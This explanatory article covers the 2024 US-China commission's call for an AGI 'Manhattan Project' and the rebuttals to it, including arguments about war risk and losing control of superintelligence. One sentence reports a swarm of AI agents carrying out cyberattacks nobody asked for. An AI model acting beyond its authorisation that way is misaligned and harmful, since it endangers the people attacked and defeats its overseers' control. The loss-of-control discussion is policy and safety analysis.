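# Rebuttals to calls for an American AGI Manhattan Project, 2024–2025

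## What the commission recommended and what became of it

In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before anyone else. AGI is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. The leading American AI companies were already trying to build it. The commission wanted the government to fund the work, treat it as a race with China and give it priority with American suppliers.

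AI researchers, security scholars and think tanks published rebuttals over the next year. Some doubted that China was racing to build AGI at all. Others argued that a crash programme, funded and directed by the state to build AGI or something stronger before any rival, would raise the risk of war and of losing control of the AI. A smaller group proposed a form of deterrence instead. The US government never openly adopted the programme, though parts of it and much of its vocabulary appeared in later laws and orders.

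### The commission and its vote

Congress set up the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in October 2000 through that year's defence authorisation act. Michael Kuiken, one of its members, says in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that Congress was debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization and permanent normal trade relations, approved both, and wanted someone to monitor China and the executive branch afterwards. Party leaders in the House and Senate appoint the 12 members. In a typical year the commission holds six hearings, each co-chaired by a Republican and a Democrat, and then publishes a report with recommendations. It cannot make policy or spend money on programmes, and Congress is free to ignore its recommendations.

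The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* came out on 19 November 2024, after hearings with 59 expert witnesses. All 12 commissioners voted to approve it. The vote covered all 32 recommendations, on matters as far apart as Iranian oil and the safety of toys sold online, so it shows that no commissioner objected to the AGI proposal enough to vote against the whole report, but not how much each of them supported it. Kuiken told Axios in early 2025 that he had proposed the idea himself.

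The commission singled out ten of its 32 recommendations as particularly significant and put AGI first. That placement looks deliberate. The full list follows chapter order, with AGI first and biotechnology second, but in the list of ten, biotechnology drops to fifth, behind import duties, tax breaks and export controls, while AGI stays first.

### What the text asks for

The commission recommended that Congress set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. It also defined AGI and proposed two specific actions.

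The commission called for both "racing to and acquiring" AGI, which are separate commitments. A government could try to acquire AGI without racing anyone, for instance by buying access to whatever a company builds, or it could back a race by private firms and never own the result. Racing also implies a competitor, and the report's case that China was one drew much of the later criticism.

The more conventional of the two actions is for Congress to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", with funding, for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. Federal agencies mostly rely on money that Congress appropriates a year at a time, and they need special authority to commit the government for longer. For a company deciding whether to build a data centre that takes years to complete, a customer with a long contract is worth far more than one that needs new funding from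 Congress every year, and lenders would presumably agree.

The other recommended action was for Congress to direct the secretary of defence to give a top-priority "DX rating" to items in what the commission called the artificial intelligence ecosystem. The rating comes from the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, a set of rules under the Korean War-era Defense Production Act. A company that receives a rated order must generally accept it, fill it ahead of unrated business where the two conflict, and pass the rating down to its own suppliers. Most military orders carry the lower DO rating, and DX orders go ahead of them. At the Pentagon, only the secretary or deputy secretary can approve DX status for a programme. Robert Gates used it in 2007 for the mine-resistant vehicles that American troops in Iraq needed against roadside bombs.

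If the AGI programme had ordered 50,000 AI chips under a DX rating, Nvidia, the main American designer of such chips, would have had to serve that order before those of Microsoft or Meta. But according to the USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), Nvidia relies on foundries such as TSMC of Taiwan, the largest in the world, to manufacture its chips. A US priority order binds firms under US jurisdiction, so it could not move a job up the queue at a plant in Taiwan. A rating also changes the order in which customers are served without adding any capacity. DX orders have no automatic precedence over one another, which makes the commission's broad wording a problem. An "ecosystem" could include chips, electrical transformers and cooling equipment for every AI company in the country, and the more orders carry the rating, the less it helps any one project.

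The text does not specify a budget, a deadline or an agency to run the programme, beyond giving the defence secretary a role in the rating. It leaves open whether one national laboratory or several competing companies would build the system, who would own it and who could switch it off. It does not mention safety testing. When Axios asked what the project would involve, Kuiken said it would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that "we sort of left that to the executive branch". Jacob Helberg, another commissioner, gave faster permits for data centres as an example of what a public-private partnership might do, according to a Reuters story carried by ThePrint. Kuiken's answer suggested a large procurement effort, while Helberg's example suggested a programme much smaller than the Manhattan Project that would mostly remove obstacles.

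### A definition with two finishing lines

The commission wrote that AGI "is generally defined" as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" and, in the same sentence, that such systems "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". These are different thresholds. A system that matched the best human at every task without surpassing them would meet only the first.

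The opening words are also vague about which humans count. A system could equal an average adult in every domain, including law and physics, and still be useless to a weapons laboratory. The closing words remove that doubt by naming the sharpest minds, but they set the bar so high that a single task at which one human expert still does better would disqualify the system. Read strictly, they come close to a description of superintelligence, which is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. ("Close to", because a machine could beat every expert by a hair, and "vastly" asks for more than that.)

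The trade outlet MeriTalk quoted the sentence with yet another verb, writing that AGI would "usurp" the sharpest human minds, where the executive summary has "surpass". The difference is probably a drafting slip, but it suggests that nobody edited the sentence very carefully.

The definition matters in practice because the programme's purpose is to reach AGI first. A contracting officer would need to know when a company had delivered. An intelligence report that "China has AGI" could mean a machine roughly on a par with office workers or one that outthinks every scientist alive, and the sensible American response would differ enormously between the two. So would the risk of loss of control, the danger that runs through most of the rebuttals, in which people can no longer meaningfully constrain what an AI system does. Human-level systems might bring this about, particularly in large numbers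 and with access to important computers, but the worry grows as systems become more capable than people, and the commission's definition covers everything from matching humans to surpassing them at every task.

The USCC's research paper *Two Loops* (March 2026) still refers readers to the 2024 report for the definition of AGI.

### The wartime model

The original Manhattan Project was the American effort, with British and Canadian help, to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. The US Army ran it from 1942 until the end of 1946, mostly under General Leslie Groves. It cost about $2 billion in 1940s dollars and employed some 130,000 people at its height, most of them at the uranium and plutonium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington. Scientists at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the weapons. By one account, the project took about 0.4% of US GDP in its peak year,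 a share that would have been roughly $120 billion in 2025.

In his Axios interview, Kuiken's main point about the precedent was that the bomb and the Apollo moon landings both came out of contracts with industry. He is right about the contracts. DuPont built and ran the Hanford plant, and the University of California managed Los Alamos. But the government paid for and owned the factories, kept the work secret, chose the designs and took the finished weapons. No contractor could have sold an atomic bomb to another customer, whereas an AI company that trained a model under a federal contract would normally expect to sell it to everyone. The 2024 text does not address this difference.

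In the 1940s, only a government would have paid for uranium separation on the scale the Manhattan Project required, but in 2025 Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent roughly $360 billion on capital projects, much of it for AI data centres. If a national programme was meant to raise AI spending to the level of the Manhattan Project, private companies had already passed that level. The programme would have needed another justification, such as security, direction or control of the result.

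### Congress and the White House

Congress was slow to respond. Kuiken and Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, spoke to Axios about the report in February 2025. At that time, commissioners were still presenting it to lawmakers and administration officials, and Congress was focused on a budget bill.

The proposal would have fitted naturally into the defence authorisation act, which Congress passes every year and fills with technology policy. The act for fiscal 2025 became law in December 2024, five weeks after the report. That was too soon to include a proposal of this size, and the act set up no AGI programme. The fiscal 2026 act, which President Trump signed in December 2025, addressed AGI by name. It ordered the secretary of defence to form a steering committee on the future of AI by April 2026. The committee's tasks include forecasting how AI might develop towards AGI,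 tracking what adversaries are doing, and drafting a policy for adopting very advanced systems and managing their risks. Congress thus asked the Pentagon to prepare for AGI, whoever might build it, but provided neither the multiyear contracts for an AGI race nor the DX rating.

The Pentagon also bought AI directly. In July 2025 it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These were the closest the federal government came in 2025 to the "contract vehicles" Kuiken had in mind, but they paid for adapting existing frontier models to military and intelligence work. Together they are worth at most $800 million, well under 1% of what one year of spending at the Manhattan Project's peak share of the economy would cost today.

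The White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, the same month. It shares the commission's premise of a contest for technological dominance and lists more than 90 federal actions. Most of them help private companies build by reducing regulation, speeding up permits for data centres and power lines, and promoting exports of American AI to allies. Others tighten chip controls, fund research on making AI systems interpretable and controllable, and have a government centre test frontier models for national security risks. The commission had wanted a DX rating to give the AGI project immediate priority in peacetime, so that it would not have to wait for parts. The Action Plan includes a similar measure for the military, directing the Pentagon to seek agreements with cloud companies for priority access to computing power in a national emergency. It does not create a state project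 to build AGI.

The executive order that launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 comes closest to the commission's proposal in tone, comparing the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The comparison was already in use at the Energy Department, which inherited the wartime laboratories. Gibbons (2026) notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" on a visit to Oak Ridge in February 2025.

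The order sets up a research platform. It directs the Energy Department to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers with the government's scientific data, train AI models for science on them, and build AI agents that can test hypotheses and automate parts of the research. The department had 60 days to propose at least 20 scientific and technical challenges, in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and semiconductors, and 270 days to show the platform working on at least one. The order provides no money itself and depends on what Congress appropriates.

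Genesis would succeed by producing a better reactor material or a faster route to a drug, whereas a programme like the one the commission recommended would succeed by producing a general system, with reactor materials as a by-product. The two aims overlap somewhat, because agents that automate research in many fields would be a step towards general ability, and the order covers national security as well as science. Still, the planned computers suggest a scientific purpose. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, reported in its newsletter that a few weeks before the order the Energy Department announced nine new supercomputers at three national laboratories. The largest, Solstice at Argonne, which Oracle helped to design, is to have 100,000 Nvidia chips. By then xAI said that it had about 200,000 chips in one cluster in Memphis. Chip counts are a crude comparison because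 the generations differ, but a government that meant to overtake the companies would hardly have planned so small a flagship.

### The commission's own later reports

The USCC's *2025 Report to Congress*, adopted unanimously like the previous one, appeared on 18 November 2025 with 28 recommendations. The commission again chose ten as the most important. Nine of those are public, and none repeats the call for an AGI programme. The tenth, number II on the list, is in a classified annex and is described only as concerning "U.S.-China advanced technology competition". Outsiders can't tell whether that means AGI, quantum computing or something else. The public record shows only that the commission stopped openly asking for the programme in its top recommendations.

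A change of personnel does not explain it. Eight of the 12 commissioners of 2024 were still serving in 2025, Kuiken among them.

On AI, the 2025 report shifted to denying China hardware. It recommended tracking technology for advanced chips and renting such chips out instead of selling them abroad. Foreign users would reach any chip above a certain power only through the cloud, where the supplier can check who the customer is. The commission kept the idea of a national race but applied it to quantum computing. It proposed a "Quantum First" goal for 2030, presumed that China was racing to build quantum computers that can break codes and probably hiding its best work, and warned that the lead might be irreversible. This proposal is noticeably better specified than the AGI one. It sets a date, names three areas of use (cryptography, drug discovery and materials science), and asks for particular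 laboratories and a software institute, so a member of Congress could turn it into a bill without first having to define its goals.

The next report moved further towards supply chains and Chinese products. In August 2026, Laurie Chen of Reuters had described the commission's new concern that China was treating data as a strategic national asset, which might give its AI an edge (*US advisory body says China’s data dominance gives it AI advantage*, 2026). The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, has a chapter on data and another on China's attempt to control the "AI stack", the layers of technology from silicon wafers to finished models. Schriver now chaired the commission and Kuiken was vice chair, so the man who had proposed the AGI programme had gained influence, although the programme itself was getting less attention.

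Radio Free Asia's Chinese-language summary, *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), reports 30 recommendations, ten of them key, and describes the main ones on AI. The commission wants independent security reviews and time-limited permits before anyone uses Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters are free to download, in critical infrastructure, national security or work with sensitive personal data. It also wants exporters of advanced AI chips to China to certify that their sales do not take manufacturing capacity that American AI needs. The summary mentions no AGI programme, but a news item that short has to omit many of the 30 recommendations.

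The rule on chip exports loosely resembles the DX rating, since both try to settle who gets scarce chips first. The priority shifted from a national AGI project in 2024 to any American buyer ahead of a Chinese one by 2026. The Senate had already put a provision with the same aim, the GAIN AI Act, into its version of the fiscal 2026 defence bill, but the final law left it out.

AGI is now less prominent in the commission's publications. The June 2026 USCC glossary, written to explain AI terms to Congress and the public, has an entry for "frontier models", the most capable models available at a given time. It mentions AGI under embodied AI, meaning AI in robots and vehicles, as something Chinese scientists think such machines might lead to.

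### Who was building frontier AI at the end of 2026

Private companies built the strongest AI models in both the United States, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google led, and China, where the companies included Alibaba and DeepSeek. Gibbons finds the comparison with nuclear weapons helpful on one point, the danger of leaving enormous responsibility with single individuals. The president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the head of an AI company, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI or Dario Amodei of Anthropic, can decide to release a model that could eventually, in the wrong hands, harm millions of people.

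The federal government remained a customer, a regulator of exports and a provider of laboratories and land. By the summer of 2026, Washington was also discussing becoming a shareholder in AI companies. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) briefed members of Congress on the subject in August, during an investment surge that some observers described as the largest any technology had driven. The brief treats government stakes mainly as a question of how to spread the wealth from AI across society. Holding shares might bring the Treasury a return and perhaps a vote, but the companies would still train the models.

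## The case for a government-led dash to AGI

The commission explained little of its reasoning in the recommendation itself. The fullest version of the argument had appeared five months earlier, in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a 165-page series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. People in Silicon Valley had discussed a state project for years, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, and Aschenbrenner's essays took the idea to a wider public. In its supporters' terms, the argument runs as follows:

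1. AGI is probably only a few years away, and superintelligence would follow soon after.
2. The first state to have superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, a lead so large that it could overcome any rival's armed forces, nuclear deterrent included.
3. China's rulers would use that advantage to dominate other countries and to make their hold on their own permanent.
4. Private companies can't keep the technology from Chinese spies, can't muster enough electricity and money by themselves, and shouldn't command a weapon of this kind.
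5. The US government therefore has to lead the work, and the sooner it starts the better.

### How near, and how decisive

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner extended recent trends to argue that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". The computing power used to train leading models was growing about threefold a year, and better algorithms provided roughly another threefold gain, for a combined gain of about tenfold a year. He also counted "unhobbling", his word for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as reasoning step by step before it answers. He judged that four years of this progress had taken models from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student, and that four more would bring another jump of that size.

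Most experts expected AGI to take longer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimated timelines have shortened a lot since then. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. Aschenbrenner's first premise looks more plausible at the end of 2026 than it did when he wrote it.

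Aschenbrenner supports the second premise with the example of the 1991 Gulf War in *The Free World Must Prevail*, one of the essays in the series. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. A US-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 3,000 or more. He argues that superintelligent systems could fit a century of military invention into less than a decade. Each year would then bring more than ten years of ordinary progress, so a lead of two or three years would match the gap of 1991. He thinks even a few months might be enough during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly improve themselves.

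But China, unlike Iraq, has hundreds of nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner's answer relies on technology that doesn't exist yet: sensors that find the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones that sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. Some of this may prove possible, but a disarming strike has to destroy nearly every warhead at the first attempt, with no realistic rehearsal. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), political scientist James Fearon argues that a well-prepared nuclear power could defeat such a strike with decoys, randomised movements and other countermeasures.

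Advocates of a lead also differ on how large it would be. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014 for a lead big enough for "complete world domination". *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that people who favour racing rarely use the term. Aschenbrenner writes of a decisive economic and military advantage, and Amodei, in 2024, wrote of "robust military superiority". The United States has arguably had such superiority for decades without being able to disarm Russia or China. A crash programme is much harder to justify if the lead would fall short of world domination, because coming second would then not be fatal.

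### Why China, and why the state

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner rated China's AI models as at best level with those of second-tier American developers. He did not claim that China was already racing to build AGI, but wrote about what would happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party "wakes up to AGI". He thought China could then catch up by stealing the algorithms and outbuilding the Americans. It could already make 7-nanometre chips, a few generations behind the best, and he reckoned that Huawei's AI chips cost two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance. He expected China to absorb the extra cost, because making the chips accounts for only a small part of the cost of a data centre. China had also added about as much electricity generating capacity in the previous decade as the entire United States has.

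Aschenbrenner fears that a Chinese victory could lead to permanent dictatorship. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who might refuse an order or join a coup, but a ruler with perfectly obedient robots would not need them. He admits that he doesn't know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions, and argues from its record, including the mass detention of Uyghurs and the crushing of Hong Kong's freedoms, and from what such power would do to anybody who held it.

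That last point weakens his own argument. In *The Project*, the essay on the government programme, he trusts American courts, laws and habits to restrain the government, citing generals who refuse illegal orders as one example. A robot army would remove that check in the United States, just as it would in China.

In the same essay he gives his reasons for preferring the state to companies, and he thinks security alone would be reason enough. He doubts that any private firm could stop China's main spy agency from stealing a model's weights if the agency made that its first priority. Weights are a model's trained parameters, and whoever copies them has the model. In his view, protecting them would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in sealed rooms and physical defence of the data centres, with help from the intelligence agencies. *America's Superintelligence Project* likewise judges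 that China has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American laboratories, but it warns that a national project would not be easy to secure either. Despite the original Manhattan Project's secrecy, the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the design of the plutonium bomb from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union.

Aschenbrenner also objects to leaving military power with "random CEOs" or unaccountable company boards. He writes that the special governance structures of AI laboratories collapsed at their first test, presumably meaning the week in November 2023 when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and then had to take him back. This argument for state control doesn't depend on China, so someone who doubts the race could accept it.

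The need for money and electricity is a weaker argument for a government project. Aschenbrenner imagined a trillion-dollar computer cluster drawing 100 gigawatts, about a fifth of average US generation, and Congress appropriating trillions for chips and power. But by 2025, private investment had already passed the scale of the original Manhattan Project. If a shortage of electricity is holding the companies back, the government can speed up permits for power stations and transmission lines without running a laboratory.

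He expected the project to be under way by 2027 or 2028. The government would work with AI companies much as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, rather than send soldiers to seize their laboratories. Leading companies would "voluntarily" merge their efforts in a joint venture with the government, a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and the Senate might confirm the people in charge. Britain, Japan, South Korea and NATO allies would join. After the dangerous period, the companies could sell civilian products again, as Boeing built its 707 airliner using what it had learned from bombers.

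Aschenbrenner calls his main claim "not normative, but descriptive", a forecast of what Washington will do once officials grasp what is coming. But he also recommends a government AGI project, calling it the only sane option and saying an early start would be better than a late one. Even if the forecast proves right, the recommendation could be wrong, since frightened governments often act unwisely. By December 2026 Washington had not set up such a project, but the dates he forecast had not yet passed.

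### A lead to spend on safety

Aschenbrenner takes loss of control seriously, unlike people who only want to go faster. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he writes that a developer might need to stop for six months during an intelligence explosion, or move a large share of its computing power to alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what their makers intend. He argues that a country two years ahead could "cash in" part of its lead for safety in this way, while a country only two months ahead could not pause without letting its rival overtake it.

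For similar reasons he dismisses a treaty during the race. Arms control in the 1980s was stable, he argues, because both superpowers kept thousands of warheads, so a country that secretly built more would not have gained much. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country that cheated could win the race. He would delay a deal until it was clear that America would win. The United States would then offer China and others non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits if they accepted safety rules and gave up their own superintelligence projects.

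Before any such offer, China would have to watch its main rival approach the power to disarm it, and then trust that rival to keep its word. Aschenbrenner himself expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes in this period, and critics have built on that point to argue that the race defeats its own purpose. A lead could also improve safety only if the leader were willing to slow down just when its systems were becoming most valuable, and if it knew how far ahead it was, which is hard when the rival's best work is secret.

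### What the commissioners said

Commissioners gave reporters shorter and rougher versions of the argument. Jacob Helberg, who was also advising the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Martina and Tong (2024) of Reuters that countries first to exploit rapid technological change "can often cause shifts in the global balance of power". This is a milder form of the second premise, because a shift in the balance falls far short of disarming a nuclear power. Helberg was bolder in saying that China "is racing towards AGI", which Aschenbrenner had treated as a future possibility five months before. *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, by the journalist Garrison Lovely, appeared in Obsolete the same day as Helberg's remark and questioned whether there was evidence that China was racing.

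Michael Kuiken, who didn't rely on such evidence, told Axios that it was critical for the United States to be the first mover. He said he had urged his fellow commissioners to assume that Chinese progress might surprise them at any time, and not to count on the intelligence agencies to warn them. This is a reasonable rule for a planner who thinks a late start can't be overcome. But it doesn't help anyone find out what China is doing, because no finding about China, however reassuring, could count against it.

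When Axios also asked Kuiken about people losing control of AGI, he replied, "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week," and added that there were definitely risks along the way. His reply deals with who should own the technology, but which government paid for it matters much less if people can't control it.

Randall Schriver thought the Trump administration would accept some regulation as events unfolded, and said he would worry more about complacency while China surged ahead. He also welcomed the timing of the news about DeepSeek, whose models had just startled American investors, because officials were then considering tighter export controls. In the published interview, which Axios condensed, neither man mentioned using a lead to gain time for safety. Without that idea, the case for a dash offers little to readers who fear the technology as much as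 they fear China.

### Leading without a state project

Many people want the United States to stay ahead in AI without wanting the government to build AGI. In the *Washington Post* in July 2024, Sam Altman of OpenAI argued that the future of AI would be either democratic or authoritarian. He called for better security at AI companies, many more data centres and power stations, clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and new international bodies to set norms. He also wanted to keep talking to China. Under his plan, companies such as OpenAI would build the technology, and the government would make that easier and set some rules.

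In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that a coalition of democracies secure the AI supply chain, scale up quickly and keep advanced chips from adversaries. The coalition would gain leverage from military superiority and from sharing the benefits of AI with "a wider and wider group of countries" that supported its strategy. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes the passage on sharing benefits. The plan is still a race, but it has no national laboratory, and much of the lead would come from holding China back.

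Amodei told ChinaTalk that he still worried about racing, especially about a close race. If the United States and China were nearly level, he said, it would be rational for both to keep pushing because of the technology's economic and military value. He saw export controls as a way to prevent the race from becoming that close. Anthropic made the same argument in a May 2026 policy paper, saying that democracies had a large lead in computing power and mostly had to avoid squandering it, though it conceded that Chinese laboratories were not far behind in model quality.

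By September 2026, Amodei wanted to slow AI progress, citing its recent acceleration and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He called for outside evaluators inside every leading company, then for common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies, and finally for coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

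However, Amodei limited the slowdown. As Bauschard (2026) summarises it in *The Race to What?*, companies in democracies can slow only by the length of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A Chinese lead, Amodei wrote, "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He was agreeing with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who in May had called keeping the American lead "of utmost importance" while the American and Chinese governments discussed AI guardrails (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Bauschard objects that Amodei never says what the lead consists of. A country can be ahead in models and behind in robotics or manufacturing, and a better benchmark score doesn't give it the capacity to build drones.

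Amodei therefore accepts much of Aschenbrenner's picture, including the idea of using a lead to work on safety, and in effect proposed to start doing so. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race at the time, and doubts that the industry should police itself. Others were hostile. President Trump declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Leavy (2026) applauded him in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. If a modest slowdown proposed by the leading company is called a gift to China, a president who proposed one in the middle of a declared national race would presumably face stronger criticism.

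Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, kept to this position in November. He still thought a full pause was infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build AI first. Under his proposal, the government would regulate AI development rather than do it itself, and legislation would include a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He also wanted Washington to work with China on safety while keeping US export controls.

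### Speed and stability between powers

In her chapter of the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, gives a different reason to move fast. She argues that the years before AGI arrives are the most dangerous, because states can't tell how close their rivals are or what they intend. She draws on Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself frighten others who can't distinguish defence from attack. AI makes this worse because progress is hidden in code, data and private computers, whereas analysts can count missiles. Reaching AGI quickly would leave less time for a fatal misjudgement.

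She also expects AGI itself to help, because governments could use it to simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade, or how sanctions would hurt the country imposing them. Leaders working from similar forecasts would misread each other less. She imagines governments and companies building separate platforms and agreeing on ways to test them, rather than one global system under the United Nations.

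The argument depends on openness, because Kreps assumes that rivals can follow each other's progress through published evaluations or the size of their computing facilities. She concedes that this is a prisoner's dilemma in which a state that opens up while its rival hides may lose out. Each side does better by hiding, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither hid. She also wants countries to treat AGI as shared infrastructure, not as a secret weapon. A sealed project of the kind Aschenbrenner describes would leave China unsure of American progress, so her chapter supports fast development in the open but not a secret dash.

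Her dates also fit poorly with his. She puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, which would make the wait long and dangerous. If it is only a year or two away, hurrying shortens the wait very little. Her historical example is the early nuclear era, from 1945 to 1962, with its crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. But the arrival of nuclear weapons did not end the uncertainty. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, so both sides had the weapon before the Korean War and the Cuban missile crisis.

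Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, takes nearly the opposite view in the same collection. He expects computers to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. He also thinks speed itself is dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety and security.

### What the case depends on

A dash makes sense only if several things are true of the technology and of China:

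- Superintelligence follows AGI quickly, and its inventions reach armed forces within a few years instead of waiting on factories and testing.
- A lead of months or a few years is enough to disarm a nuclear power.
- China is racing already, or would race even if the United States held back.
- A state project keeps its secrets better than companies do and doesn't lose the lead through bureaucracy.
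- Researchers can learn to control superintelligence in the time that a realistic lead would buy.

It also requires certain choices from governments:

- China does not attack or sabotage the American project as it nears success.
- American leaders know how far ahead they are and agree to slow down when safety demands it.
- Neither side would trust a limit on AI before one of them had clearly won.
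- The United States keeps its promises to the losers, and its own institutions can still restrain whoever commands the system.

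## The argument that such a race defeats its own purpose

The case for racing to build superintelligence assumes that it could overcome even a nuclear power. In *The Manhattan Trap*, published a month after the commission's report, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that assumption and argue that it makes racing a terrible idea. Corin Katzke worked at Convergence Analysis, a research group, and Gideon Futerman at the University of Oxford. They call their argument an internal critique, meaning that they grant what supporters of a race believe and ask what follows from it. Readers can therefore follow the reasoning without settling when superintelligence will arrive or whether China is racing.

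### What the argument grants

"The Manhattan Trap" grants that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage to the first state to build it. It argues that such an advantage requires a sudden jump in military capability and a way to defeat nuclear deterrents. If capability rose gradually, rivals could keep up by building their own systems, or they would see the threat coming and interfere.

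They also grant that states are rational, well informed about superintelligence and concerned above all with their own survival. People who favour racing need a similar assumption, because a government that didn't know what superintelligence could do would have no reason to rush to build it.

Katzke and Futerman then describe three barriers a state would have to clear in turn. It would have to build the system without provoking a war, keep control of it, and stop the people in charge of it from taking over the country. They don't estimate the chance of success at each barrier. But if the chances were independent, even a government with an 80% chance at each would clear all three only about half the time.

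### War and the espionage dilemma

Nuclear states are reluctant to attack each other largely because the victim could still retaliate. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to make a first strike less tempting by favouring weapons that could survive one. An AGI system that could find and destroy those weapons would make a first strike more tempting again. A nuclear-armed rival would then see an American project close to completion as a threat to its existence, and might launch a preventive attack on data centres and chip factories. The rival could not wait, because by assumption nobody could resist the finished system.

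Although full-scale American retaliation would be about as bad for China as losing the race, Katzke and Futerman argue that Chinese leaders might still try a smaller attack, such as a cyber, conventional or even tactical nuclear strike, expecting the war to stay limited. They cite a war game by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues in which the states that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. The game is weak evidence about real governments, because players don't risk losing their cities.

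China could also steal the technology instead of attacking the project, which the paper calls a dilemma. If spies can reach the project's research and model weights, China keeps pace at little cost and the American effort helps its rival. If security keeps the spies out, China can't catch up by theft and has more reason to attack. Very tight security has other drawbacks too, since intense surveillance may put off the best researchers and gathering the work in a few protected places makes it easier to destroy in one strike.

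The dilemma is a good one, but its two outcomes are harmful in different ways. A leak ends the United States' lead, but it also weakens China's reason to attack, since China no longer expects to lose. Someone who feared war more than a tie might prefer the leak.

According to Katzke and Futerman, a dash could avoid a serious risk of war only if at least one of these conditions held:

- **China has not grasped what superintelligence could do.** In that case, they say, the United States has no reason to race, because the argument for racing assumes that its rivals are racing too.
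- **The United States hides how close it is.** They think this unlikely, because a rival could watch the project's energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers.
- **China thinks it has a good enough chance of winning not to risk an attack.** This requires a very close race, with almost all AI resources devoted to getting there first and no time to spare for safety.

The condition about a close race is the biggest problem for Aschenbrenner, who wanted the United States to have a long lead so that it could use part of it for safety work. A lead long enough to allow a six-month pause could also convince China that it was losing. The United States would have to be far ahead while China believed the race was close, which would require secrecy that the authors have already judged unlikely.

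But the list of conditions is incomplete. China could understand superintelligence, see the Americans pulling ahead and expect to lose, yet still hold back because it feared retaliation or doubted that a few strikes would delay the project for long. Katzke and Futerman show that a rational rival might attack, but not that it probably would.

### Losing control of the winning system

If the United States finished the project without a war, it would still have to control the resulting system. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage makes loss of control both more harmful and more likely. The harm is greater because a system able to overwhelm great powers' armed forces would also threaten the state that built it.

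Their argument about the likelihood of losing control starts with what a decisive system would have to beat: every other advanced AI in use at the time, existing armed forces, and any plausible coalition of the two. It could hardly get that far ahead unless its abilities had grown extremely fast, perhaps because AI was doing the research. Control methods that worked on one generation might then fail on the next, and researchers would have little time to find new ones. A race makes this worse by drawing people and money away from research on control.

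The paper states that it takes no position on how likely loss of control is, yet its discussion ends by calling the probability "high". Its reasoning shows only that the probability would be *higher* than under slower progress. If superintelligence turned out to be easy to control, very fast progress might raise the risk only from tiny to small.

In *The Hopium Wars*, published in October 2024, Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, attacked the "entente", Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies to get ahead in AI. Tegmark calls the contest for AGI a "suicide race" rather than an arms race, which he says leaves the winner better off than the loser. In a suicide race, he argues, both sides lose massively if either one finishes, because people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it.

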